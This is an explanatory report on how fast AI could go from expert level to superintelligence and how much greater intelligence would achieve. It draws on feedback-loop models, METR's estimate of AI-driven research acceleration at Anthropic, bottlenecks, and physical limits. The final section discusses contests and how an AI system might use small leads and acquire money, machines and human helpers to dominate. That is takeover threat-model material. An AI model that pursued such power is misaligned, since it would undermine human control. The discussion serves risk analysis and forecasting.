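| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | 1,580 respondents for the whole survey |
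| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2098 | Same survey |

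## How fast do takeoff models expect the gap to widen?

Most published takeoff models expect AI to go from expert level to superintelligence within a few months to a few years, though they also allow for progress slowing down. In all of these models, AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The fast and slow cases differ mainly in how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much a shortage of chips for experiments would hold research back. In November 2026 METR reported that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic withheld most of the details.

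### The feedback loop and r

Suppose AI systems do all the work of AI researchers, and the company running them keeps the same number of chips. The systems look for ways to make AI software more efficient, so that the same work takes fewer calculations. Once they have doubled its efficiency, the chips can run twice as many copies of the systems, which then work on doubling it again. This is a version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion that people can quantify.

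Twice as many researchers won't necessarily find the next doubling sooner, because people usually make the easy improvements first. Modellers describe this with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research done on the problem so far. As a formula,

efficiency ∝ (cumulative effort)^r

If r is 1.2 and researchers have put in 100 units of effort so far, they must multiply that total by 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, to double efficiency, which takes another 78 units. The next doubling needs 1.78 times as much work, or 139 units. But twice as many AI researchers now share the work, so it takes only as long as 69.5 units would have taken before. That is 89% of the time the previous doubling took, and each later doubling also takes 89% as long as the one before it.

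In general, the work needed grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) per doubling while the workforce grows by a factor of 2:

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the extra workers and the extra difficulty cancel out, and efficiency grows at a constant rate. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table shows how long a 10,000-fold gain (13.3 doublings) takes if the first doubling takes six months.

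| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 283% | About 270,000 years |
| 0.7 | 135% | 73 years |
| 1 | 100% | 6.6 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | 3.6 years |
| 2 | 71% | 1.7 years |
| 3.6 | 61% | 1.3 years |

The longest times show only that the loop would contribute little if r were low. They are not forecasts, because companies would keep buying chips, which would improve AI even without the loop.

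For r = 1.2, the model's doublings get shorter so steadily that infinitely many of them fit into four years and seven months. Genewein and colleagues call this growth hyperbolic, and they expect real systems to slow down long before reaching infinity, resulting in an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research. We can use r to tell whether progress would speed up at first, but not where it would stop.

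### What the 10,000 multiplies

The 10,000 in the table is a multiple of software efficiency. With that gain, a company could do the same AI work with a ten-thousandth of the calculations, or 10,000 times as much work with the same chips. It does not mean that any system has become 10,000 times as intelligent.

Developers can use greater efficiency to run more copies, run them faster or make each one more capable. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) illustrates this with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research of how a million-fold gain might be divided. In this example, there are initially 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. After the gain, there are 30 million systems, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person, and their lead over the top human expert is about three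 times the top expert's lead over a median expert.

Davidson and Houlden's forecast starts with a factor of a million but doesn't give an intelligence multiplier. Running a thousand times as many copies at four times the speed accounts for a factor of 4,000. The other factor of 250 goes into making each system more capable, and they measure the resulting gain against differences between people. Their AI researchers would pass the AI Futures Project's bar for superintelligence in their own field, which is a lead twice the size of such a difference.

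### Estimates of r and the length of takeoff

Researchers estimate r from the history of software. If cumulative research on some problem doubled three times over a decade while efficiency doubled four times, r was about 1.3. Epoch AI's estimates include about 1.4 for programs that recognise images and 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from such evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns.

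The historical estimates are hard to apply to automated research. Efficiency is easy to measure on a fixed task, but estimating past research effort requires guessing who worked on what. Human researchers also gained computing power as their numbers grew, while the loop in the simple model has to run on existing chips.

Davidson and Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. This range covers everything in the table above, from 270,000 years to 15 months. If the probability is spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, there is a 58% chance that r is above 1. Their model has two other main inputs. One is how much software progress speeds up when a company first deploys AI that can do all its research, which they put at 2 to 32 times. The other is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

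The initial speed-up matters because it shortens every doubling. Software that becomes three times as efficient each year doubles in efficiency in about seven and a half months. If AI researchers speed this up eightfold, the first doubling takes about four weeks. With r at 1.2, a 10,000-fold gain would then take about seven months instead of several years, if software can improve that much.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. At Genewein and colleagues' rate of tenfold growth a year, three years of progress would multiply effective compute by 1,000, and ten years would multiply it by ten billion. But Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't have much faith in its exact numbers. The model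 does show that assumptions well inside the historical range could lead to either a very large burst of progress or a small one.

Tom Davidson's earlier model, from 2023, gave a median of about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, and he expected superintelligence within another year. For the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, a toy model of his gave about a year until superintelligence, according to Lifland and colleagues. That result assumes that software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating, and r is meant to measure whether they can.

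### The AI Futures Model and research taste

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 takeoff forecast estimated that a superhuman AI researcher would multiply the speed of algorithmic progress by 25, a superintelligent one by 250, and superintelligence in general by 2,000. At 2,000 times the speed, a century of algorithmic progress would take about 18 days. These multipliers are large, like Masayoshi Son's, but they describe the speed of research rather than how smart the AI is.

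The project's later model divides research into writing code, running experiments and choosing which experiments to run. Once AI writes all the code, faster coding adds less and less, because a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments. Further acceleration must come mostly from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. If the best human researcher has four times the research taste of the median one, an AI that improves from the median level to the best can make four times as much progress with the same number of experiments.

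Better research taste leads to better AI, which may have better taste still. Whether this makes takeoff fast depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If it does, each step takes less time than the last. If it improves more slowly, progress depends on additional chips. r describes the same comparison for the whole workforce instead of one skill. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also treats taste as the main thing that people still contribute, and expects the rest to follow quickly once AI surpasses them at it.

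In April 2026, Eli Lifland's median forecast for AI better than top experts at virtually everything was about three years after his median for full coding automation. Daniel Kokotajlo's medians were only about one year apart, though both forecasters used the same model. The difference between two medians isn't quite the same as the median length of takeoff. Both intervals also end before takeoff does, because the project's superintelligence milestone comes later.

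### A slower loop through the economy

GATE, Epoch AI's model, has a longer feedback loop. AI automates some tasks, which raises economic output. People invest part of the extra output in chips and research, and the resulting AI can automate more tasks. With the model's default settings, AI can do every task by 2034, and economic growth speeds up well before then because partial automation already raises output.

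GATE measures takeoff by the share of tasks AI can do and by economic growth, and it doesn't estimate how far AI's intelligence would exceed ours. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* groups GATE with Davidson's 2023 work and *AI 2027* as studies of how AGI could accelerate growth.

New chip factories take years to build, while a better algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as someone finds it. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, therefore separates the feedback loop in which AI improves only software from loops in which it also improves chip technology or chip production. If the software loop is weak, the others could still cause a takeoff, but it would probably be slower.

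### METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic

Until 2026, most of these models started from guesses about how much AI already helped with AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence so far. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

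The main public measurement is METR's finding of a 1.9-fold faster rise in scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

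The loop is still at an early stage. AI mostly assists people at Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Davidson and Houlden's models begin at full automation, so a doubled pace before that point suggests the later speed-up could be large. But we cannot infer r from the doubled pace, because even with r below 1, a new tool can speed up research for a while before harder problems cancel the gain.

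The AI Futures Project estimates a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, an outcome to which its own model had given less than a 4% chance. The estimate follows roughly from METR's figures. An index that rises 1.9 times as fast as before has gained 0.9 times its old pace, and adding AI's 80% share of that gain (0.72) to the original 1 gives about 1.7.

### Why 1.7 times the progress takes more than 1.7 times the productivity

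An AI company could make its staff 1.7 times as productive but speed up overall progress by far less than 1.7 times, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from both larger training runs and better software, and researchers mainly speed up the software. If training runs keep growing at their usual rate, software progress has to more than double for total progress to double. If software normally supplies half the progress, it has to triple its contribution, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total. If it normally supplies two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast as before.

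Software progress, in turn, depends on experiments as well as on people's work. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, with equal weights for the two:

software progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Under this formula, tripling software progress without more computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty in the size and cause of the speed-up and gets a range of four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because several months of faster progress have used up many of the easier ideas.

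By the same method, the 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires software progress to be 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast, depending on whether software normally supplies two thirds or half of the total. Squaring those numbers shows that staff would have to be roughly four to six times as productive, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. By contrast, staff only 1.7 times as productive would make software progress 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 15–20% faster.

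"Productive" here means that each person works faster. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes in the rest of the world. Hiring more people is a poor substitute because output on a shared project rises more slowly than headcount, as it does with copies of an AI agent.

Estimates of the productivity gain needed to double overall progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about five times, or about eight times on the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic had said the gain would need to be about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly 40 times if staff were four times as productive. If Anthropic was right, its staff are probably not yet productive enough for AI to have doubled the pace, and METR has either overestimated the acceleration or given AI too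 much of the credit for it.

### How good the evidence is

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That figure had doubled in a few months, according to The Indian Express. Cotra notes that it is surprisingly close to her estimate of ten.

But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR had experienced programmers do some tasks with AI and others without it. The programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Today's tools are far better, so the result is a poor guide to the size of current gains, but it is a good reason to distrust a poll. METR treated the Slack answers as very weak evidence, since employees voted with emoji and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by as much. In May 2026, METR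 surveyed people on how much AI had raised the value of their work, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they had the earlier results in mind.

METR had already criticized a survey that Anthropic used as evidence about automated research. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

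Code output is a crude measure, but it doesn't rely on people's impressions. In a July 2026 note, METR calculated how much more productive researchers at Anthropic would be if they produced eight times as much code as before. If coding had filled half their time and the new code was as good as the old, they would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive under the Cobb–Douglas formula. In Cotra's framework, that would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. The calculation leaves out later models and any help AI gives with other work, so it doesn't contradict METR's estimate of two. But the result is nearer the bottom of METR's range than the middle.

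The benchmark measurement also depends on which assumptions and models are used. According to Brinsa, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty about each model's score. With other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of those alternatives fit about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make its later acceleration look greater than it was.

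Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued for years against a sudden intelligence explosion, lists further sceptical readings in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* The change could be a single jump, or it could reflect developers tuning their models to the measurements or shifting training compute towards reinforcement learning. As Brinsa notes, a single jump looks less likely because the newest unreleased models continued the faster trend. Those models are much weaker evidence against tuning.

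METR based its conclusion on more than the benchmark, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but thought publishing the details could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

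Much therefore depends on METR's judgement. METR took no payment for the work, and most but not all of the team agreed with the central estimate. METR saw the data but did not ask to test the unreleased models.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it could have gained from appearing to make fast progress. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version of an earlier Anthropic report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That version, released in August, put the speedup at less than a factor of two, while one indicator in the private version implied 1.97, by METR's calculation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's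 early warning threshold.

It seems likely that Anthropic has sped up and that AI is an important reason. The factor of two is much less certain, and AI's share of the speedup is even less certain.

### Would a shortage of experiments stop the loop?

The simple model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. In practice, researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's formula, and computing power stays fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research output by only 41%. Each doubling of efficiency then comes sooner than the last only if r is above 2. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before, and the 10,000-fold gain takes about 40 years instead of three and a half.

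The usual reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can test twice as many models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments grows along with the workforce and the threshold returns to 1. This works if results from small experiments carry over to large models. If an idea has to be tested at nearly the scale of the newest model, and the newest model always uses most of the chips, the number of useful experiments hardly grows.

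Better research taste could help even then, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. The AI Futures Project gives taste so much weight for this reason. But taste may be hard to train, because developers can reward a model for correct code in seconds, while they may have to wait months to find out whether a research direction was good.

Training time could also slow the loop. Developers take months to train a leading model from scratch, and researchers can't study it before it exists, however many or brilliant they are. Eth and Davidson concluded that there were possible ways around both this bottleneck and the expense of experiments. For example, a company could keep improving an existing model instead of starting again, or use each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. Both options have drawbacks. A shorter run, for instance, usually produces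 a weaker model than a full one.

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, according to its summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR was not confident in this finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis, so outsiders can't examine the evidence that matters most to this dispute.

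### Do harder ideas make an explosion unlikely?

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that predictions of an intelligence explosion assume a kind of growth that is rare and hard to sustain. Good ideas become harder to find, and speeding up one part of a process tends to create a bottleneck in another. By the 2010s, for example, the chip industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density at the same pace.

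That example still leaves room for an accelerating feedback loop. Over the same four decades or so, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which corresponds to an r of roughly 5. If better chips had automatically produced more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated even as ideas became harder to find. r already includes this growing difficulty, which prevents acceleration only when r is below 1.

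Thorstad's other points are stronger. Even if r has been high in the past, it may not stay high, particularly near the limits of what software can do. He also doubts that intelligence would rise in proportion to improvements in hardware and software. Scaling laws support this doubt, since each halving of a language model's prediction error has taken about a million times as much compute. Progress in efficiency could therefore accelerate for years while intelligence grew much more steadily.

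Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion from the same considerations. She agrees that ideas get harder to find, so AI must give researchers more and more help just to sustain the new pace. But that help has been growing quickly. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year, though she calls this extrapolation naive because it assumes no obstacles.

Ramez Naam argues that data on real work at OpenAI and Google show AI to be much less capable, and improving more slowly, than the benchmarks behind the forecasts suggest. If he is right, full automation of research is further off than METR's index implies, and so is the stage when the simple model applies. His argument is weaker against the feedback loop itself, because AI that needs close supervision can still speed up research, and some of METR's evidence came from interviews about actual work.

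Hanson suspects that intelligence consists largely of many separate skills, so that even accelerating gains in mathematics and coding would not produce general superintelligence. A software loop needs only the skills of AI research, so it could run for some time with AI that was mediocre at everything else. Hanson and the people who expect superintelligence have long disagreed about whether the resulting AI would then learn other jobs easily. The AI Futures Project's step from the best AI researcher to AI that surpasses top experts in every field depends on the same question.

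The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", whose effects will arrive over decades because new methods have to become useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. This is a strong argument about hospitals, courts and factories, where mistakes have serious consequences and the rules change slowly. It applies less well to an AI company that uses its current models to improve the next one, because the company can adopt a new tool the day it works.

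So a fast takeoff in research could happen alongside slow change in the wider economy. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect this combination. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

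## Would a far greater intelligence achieve proportionally more?

In most kinds of work, a far greater intelligence would not achieve proportionally more. Measurements 10,000 times as accurate as today's might extend useful weather forecasts to a little over twice their present length. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guesses that millions of AI geniuses would speed up biology about tenfold. In a contest, however, a small lead can win almost everything. The link between intelligence and results differs from task to task, so the multipliers people quote as a sign of AI's power don't measure it directly.

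### The room above human intelligence

Brains work under constraints that machines don't share. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, three million times slower than light. The newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective adds that a brain must grow from a few thousand genes and fold up inside a skull, while developers can keep enlarging an artificial network as long as they have the computing power.

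Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* argues that extra neurons or faster signals would soon run into physical limits because neurons communicate through noisy chemical exchanges. Our brains may therefore be close to the best that neurons can do, but this limit doesn't apply to chips.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain's computation is half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. A reader replied in the discussion of that post that the brain's efficiency hardly matters, since a machine could be as large as a factory and use the output of a power plant. A one-gigawatt plant produces enough electricity for 50 million brains.

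Another argument is that evolution had little time to improve our brains between when they could support a civilisation and when people built one, so human intelligence may be near the minimum that civilisation requires. Technically Exists (2018), a personal blog, says this minimum is unlikely to also be the maximum that physics allows.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI will stop near human level. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to stop there, at least for groups of AI systems working together. But the arguments don't show how far above human level AI could get, or what a mind far more intelligent than ours would accomplish.

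### How AlphaZero passed centuries of human play

People have studied chess for centuries. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaZero only the rules and had it play against itself. After four hours on about 5,000 specialised chips, it was stronger than Stockfish, a program that was already far better than any person. The fully trained version won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. During training, AlphaZero rediscovered the 12 most popular human openings.

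AlphaZero did this while examining 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. It was better at judging which moves to consider, and that more than made up for searching 875 times more slowly.

Its predecessor in the board game Go, AlphaGo Zero, became superhuman after three days of training, without studying any human games, as MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* describes. After 40 days its Elo rating was almost 5,200, while the best human, Ke Jie, had about 3,700, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). Taken at face value, a gap of 1,500 points means AlphaGo Zero would have odds of about 5,600 to 1 of beating him. That is more than half of Masayoshi Son's 10,000, but it measures only the odds of winning at one game.

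Board games are unusually favourable to machines. A program knows all the rules and can play millions of practice games in a few hours, but no one can run millions of clinical trials that quickly. Games also limit how much skill can achieve. Silver and colleagues note that experts believe perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect player could not beat an opponent who made no mistakes.

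### What intelligence cannot get around

Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list six kinds of limits:

- Physics sets a maximum speed for signals and a minimum energy for erasing information.
- Experiments on living things or economies happen in real time unless a simulation can replace them.
- Building things takes time, energy and materials.
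- Measurements have finite precision, which limits prediction and control.
- Some problems need more computation than any machine could perform.
- Logic rules out some tasks entirely, such as writing a program that can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. The speed of light, for instance, is a firm limit, but it is so far above the speed of nerve signals that it hardly restricts how much faster than people an AI could be. To learn whether a limit matters for a task, one has to work out how close people already are to it.

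### Why better measurements add so few days of forecast

Weather is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring today's conditions grow into large errors in the forecast. If the error grows tenfold every T days, then

error after t days = starting error × 10^(t/T)

Suppose the forecast is useful until its error reaches some fixed size. Making the measurements ten times as accurate keeps it useful for T more days, so making them 10,000 times as accurate keeps it useful for 4T more days, because 10,000 is 10⁴.

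*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) provides a realistic value for T. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, from pairs of nearly identical starting conditions. The difference between the two forecasts in each pair doubled about once a day, so it grew tenfold in about 3.3 days. At that rate, the 10,000-fold improvement would add about 13 days, extending useful forecasts from about 10 days ahead to about 23.

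Even this may be too generous. Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend forecasts by up to five days, and by much less for small events such as thunderstorms. They concluded that a limit of around two weeks probably remains even with a nearly perfect model and measurements.

In one test, their forecast from 24 December 2015 failed to predict a cold spell in northern Europe 15 days later. When they changed the starting conditions by only a tenth of the current measurement uncertainty, one of the new forecasts predicted slightly warm weather in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States. If their limit is real, the formula stops working after the first few days of improvement, and the other factors of ten add almost nothing.

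Other meteorologists have questioned the study's methods (*Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”*, 2020). Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit itself. For 732 dates and times in 2020, they searched for the starting conditions from which GraphCast would best reproduce the weather that followed. Using those conditions reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, some skill lasted 33 days.

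Those results are not forecasts, because the method uses the later weather to choose the starting conditions, and nobody yet knows how to find such conditions in advance. Some of the gain also came from cancelling GraphCast's mistakes. In a different weather model, the same starting conditions reduced the error at four days by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat today's best estimate of a limit as a law of nature. A superintelligence might forecast beyond two weeks, but its errors would still grow exponentially.

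### Problems that outgrow any computer

Chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions and its Japanese relative shogi about 10⁷¹, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Stockfish, a chess program, examines 70 million positions a second. At that rate, examining every chess position once would take about 4.5 × 10³¹ years. A computer 10,000 times as fast would still need 4.5 × 10²⁷ years, far longer than the age of the universe.

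Looking further ahead takes far more calculation for the same reason. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so each extra move of depth multiplies the calculation in an exhaustive search by about 35. A search running ten thousand times faster would therefore see fewer than three moves further in the same time, counting both players' moves.

AlphaZero played superhuman chess without examining every position. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute force fails in nearly every realistic problem, and that progress comes from searching more cleverly. They also note that theoretical limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate answers can be good enough. For example, ordinary software can find a delivery company a route among a thousand stops that is short enough to use, even if it isn't provably the shortest.

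We also don't know where some of these limits lie. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, roughly, that certain logic problems unavoidably become exponentially harder as they grow. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it among recent results by AI systems. If one is correct, some problems need less computation than most experts had assumed, though they could still be very hard.

*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a LessWrong post, applies similar reasoning to intelligence. It estimates that the roughly 90-point spread of human IQ scores corresponds to nearly a hundredfold difference in training compute, so each tenfold increase would add about 45 points. Son's 2017 prediction of an IQ of 10,000 would require 220 such increases, or 10²²⁰ times as much compute, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. According to the post, even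 an IQ of 3,000 may be beyond physical limits. The exact numbers mean little because IQ has no clear meaning so far above the human range. But if returns to compute are anything like logarithmic, the largest multipliers cannot come from hardware alone.

### When a few more correct answers change everything

Logarithmic returns can still have large effects. *Why do people think intelligence will be easy* considers a forecaster whose accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, then to 87.5% and so on. Each step halves the mistakes but adds only half as many correct predictions as the step before. The post gives this as a reason to expect sharply diminishing returns to intelligence.

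The benefit of more accurate predictions depends largely on how people use them. Suppose a person makes the right decision 90% of the time, and an AI makes 10,000 times fewer mistakes, so it is right 99.999% of the time. On single decisions, the AI is right only 1.11 times as often. But if a plan succeeds only when all 100 of its decisions are right, the person succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts and the AI succeeds 99.9% of the time, which is nearly 38,000 times as often.

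The second result exaggerates the difference in ordinary life, because people notice and correct mistakes. It applies best to work that allows few corrections, such as landing a spacecraft on another planet.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output a business gets from one more worker or machine the marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes applying the same idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

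Amodei names five things that could hold back a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, unpredictable complexity, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. The list overlaps with DeepMind's but adds people, who may refuse to change what they do even when the advice is good. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, but not around the laws of physics.

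He then applies the idea to biology, imagining AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million researcher-years of thinking each year. Yet his central guess is that such AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, or about ten times the normal pace.

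Amodei gives several reasons to expect AI to speed up progress in biology as much as tenfold. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of progress in the field. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

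This is reasonable evidence that more talent would help, but it relies on hindsight. CRISPR looks obvious now because it worked, and biologists in the 1980s had many other odd findings that would have produced nothing useful. A smarter researcher would still have had to find the right one, perhaps by testing many of them.

Amodei doubts that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of earlier ones. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which is at least as fast on average. The two views are consistent if there is a fixed delay. A discovery that needs three years of sequential experiments can't be finished in one year, but over ten years AI could run thousands of such sequences in parallel.

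He also expects these limits to weaken the effect of AI that builds better AI. He thinks that AI would keep getting smarter quickly, but that other factors would increasingly determine how fast the rest of science moved.

### Waiting for experiments, and needing fewer of them

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that minds thinking 1,000 times faster would not necessarily produce technology 1,000 times faster. They compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. With a car ten times as fast as the horse, the trip takes 1 hour and 12 minutes, only 2.5 times as quick. A vehicle 10,000 times as fast would cut the travel to less than a second, but the trip could never be more than three times as quick because the hour in the shop would remain.

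The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If half the time on a research project goes to thinking and half to waiting for results, a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast finishes the project only about twice as quickly.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this limit is less severe than it looks, because more thought can reduce the waiting. A better scientist may find the answer in old data, choose a faster test or run many rough tests at once. They suggest that AI could order one bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering each drug separately. Human teams also find such savings. The Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, partly because its methods improved.

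Their main example of doing without new data is Einstein. Astronomers didn't confirm his theory of gravity with new observations until the solar eclipse of 1919, but it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so a careful thinker could have accepted it before the eclipse. That is a good argument against waiting for unnecessary tests, but Einstein's theory still needed measurements of Mercury that astronomers had gathered over many years.

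Sometimes the necessary observations do not exist. Amodei points out that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner.

Greater intelligence could shorten drug trials by designing drugs with obvious benefits, though not through better analysis of the results. Suppose half of patients survive with the old treatment and 52% with a new one. By a standard statistical rule, researchers need about 10,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With only 100 in each, chance would usually hide it, however clever the analyst. But if a better drug raised survival to 90%, about 20 patients in each group would be enough. Amodei similarly argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely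 work.

### When a small lead is enough

Competition works differently because the prize depends on doing better than a rival. A company that files a patent one day before its competitor gets the whole patent. Yudkowsky and Soares write in If Anyone Builds It that groups have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others, as the Spanish conquistadors did. They add that these advantages can compound, since the winner of one contest often enters the next with more resources.

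Economists describe such contests with a formula for the chance of winning:

chance of winning = aᵐ ÷ (aᵐ + bᵐ)

Here a and b are the two sides' strengths in something measurable, such as speed, and m is how much strength matters compared with luck. The table shows the stronger side's chance of winning.

| Lead over the rival | Mostly luck (m = 0.1) | Mixed (m = 1) | Mostly strength (m = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
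| 10% | 50.2% | 52.4% | 87% |
| Twofold | 51.7% | 66.7% | 99.9999% |
| 10,000-fold | 71.5% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |

In a contest that depends mostly on strength, a side with a 10% lead wins 87% of the time, which is far more than a proportional gain. But increasing the lead from twofold to 10,000-fold adds almost nothing. In such conflicts, whether AI will be ten or 10,000 times as capable as people may matter much less than whether it will be clearly ahead.

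Contests also depend on what each side starts with. Even a brilliant chess player cannot checkmate anyone with only a king. The conquistadors had many local allies, and smallpox killed huge numbers of their opponents, so their victories are weak evidence of what intelligence alone can achieve. An AI system with no money, machines or human helpers would have little power at first, but intelligence can help it acquire all of these, particularly if people are eager to provide them.

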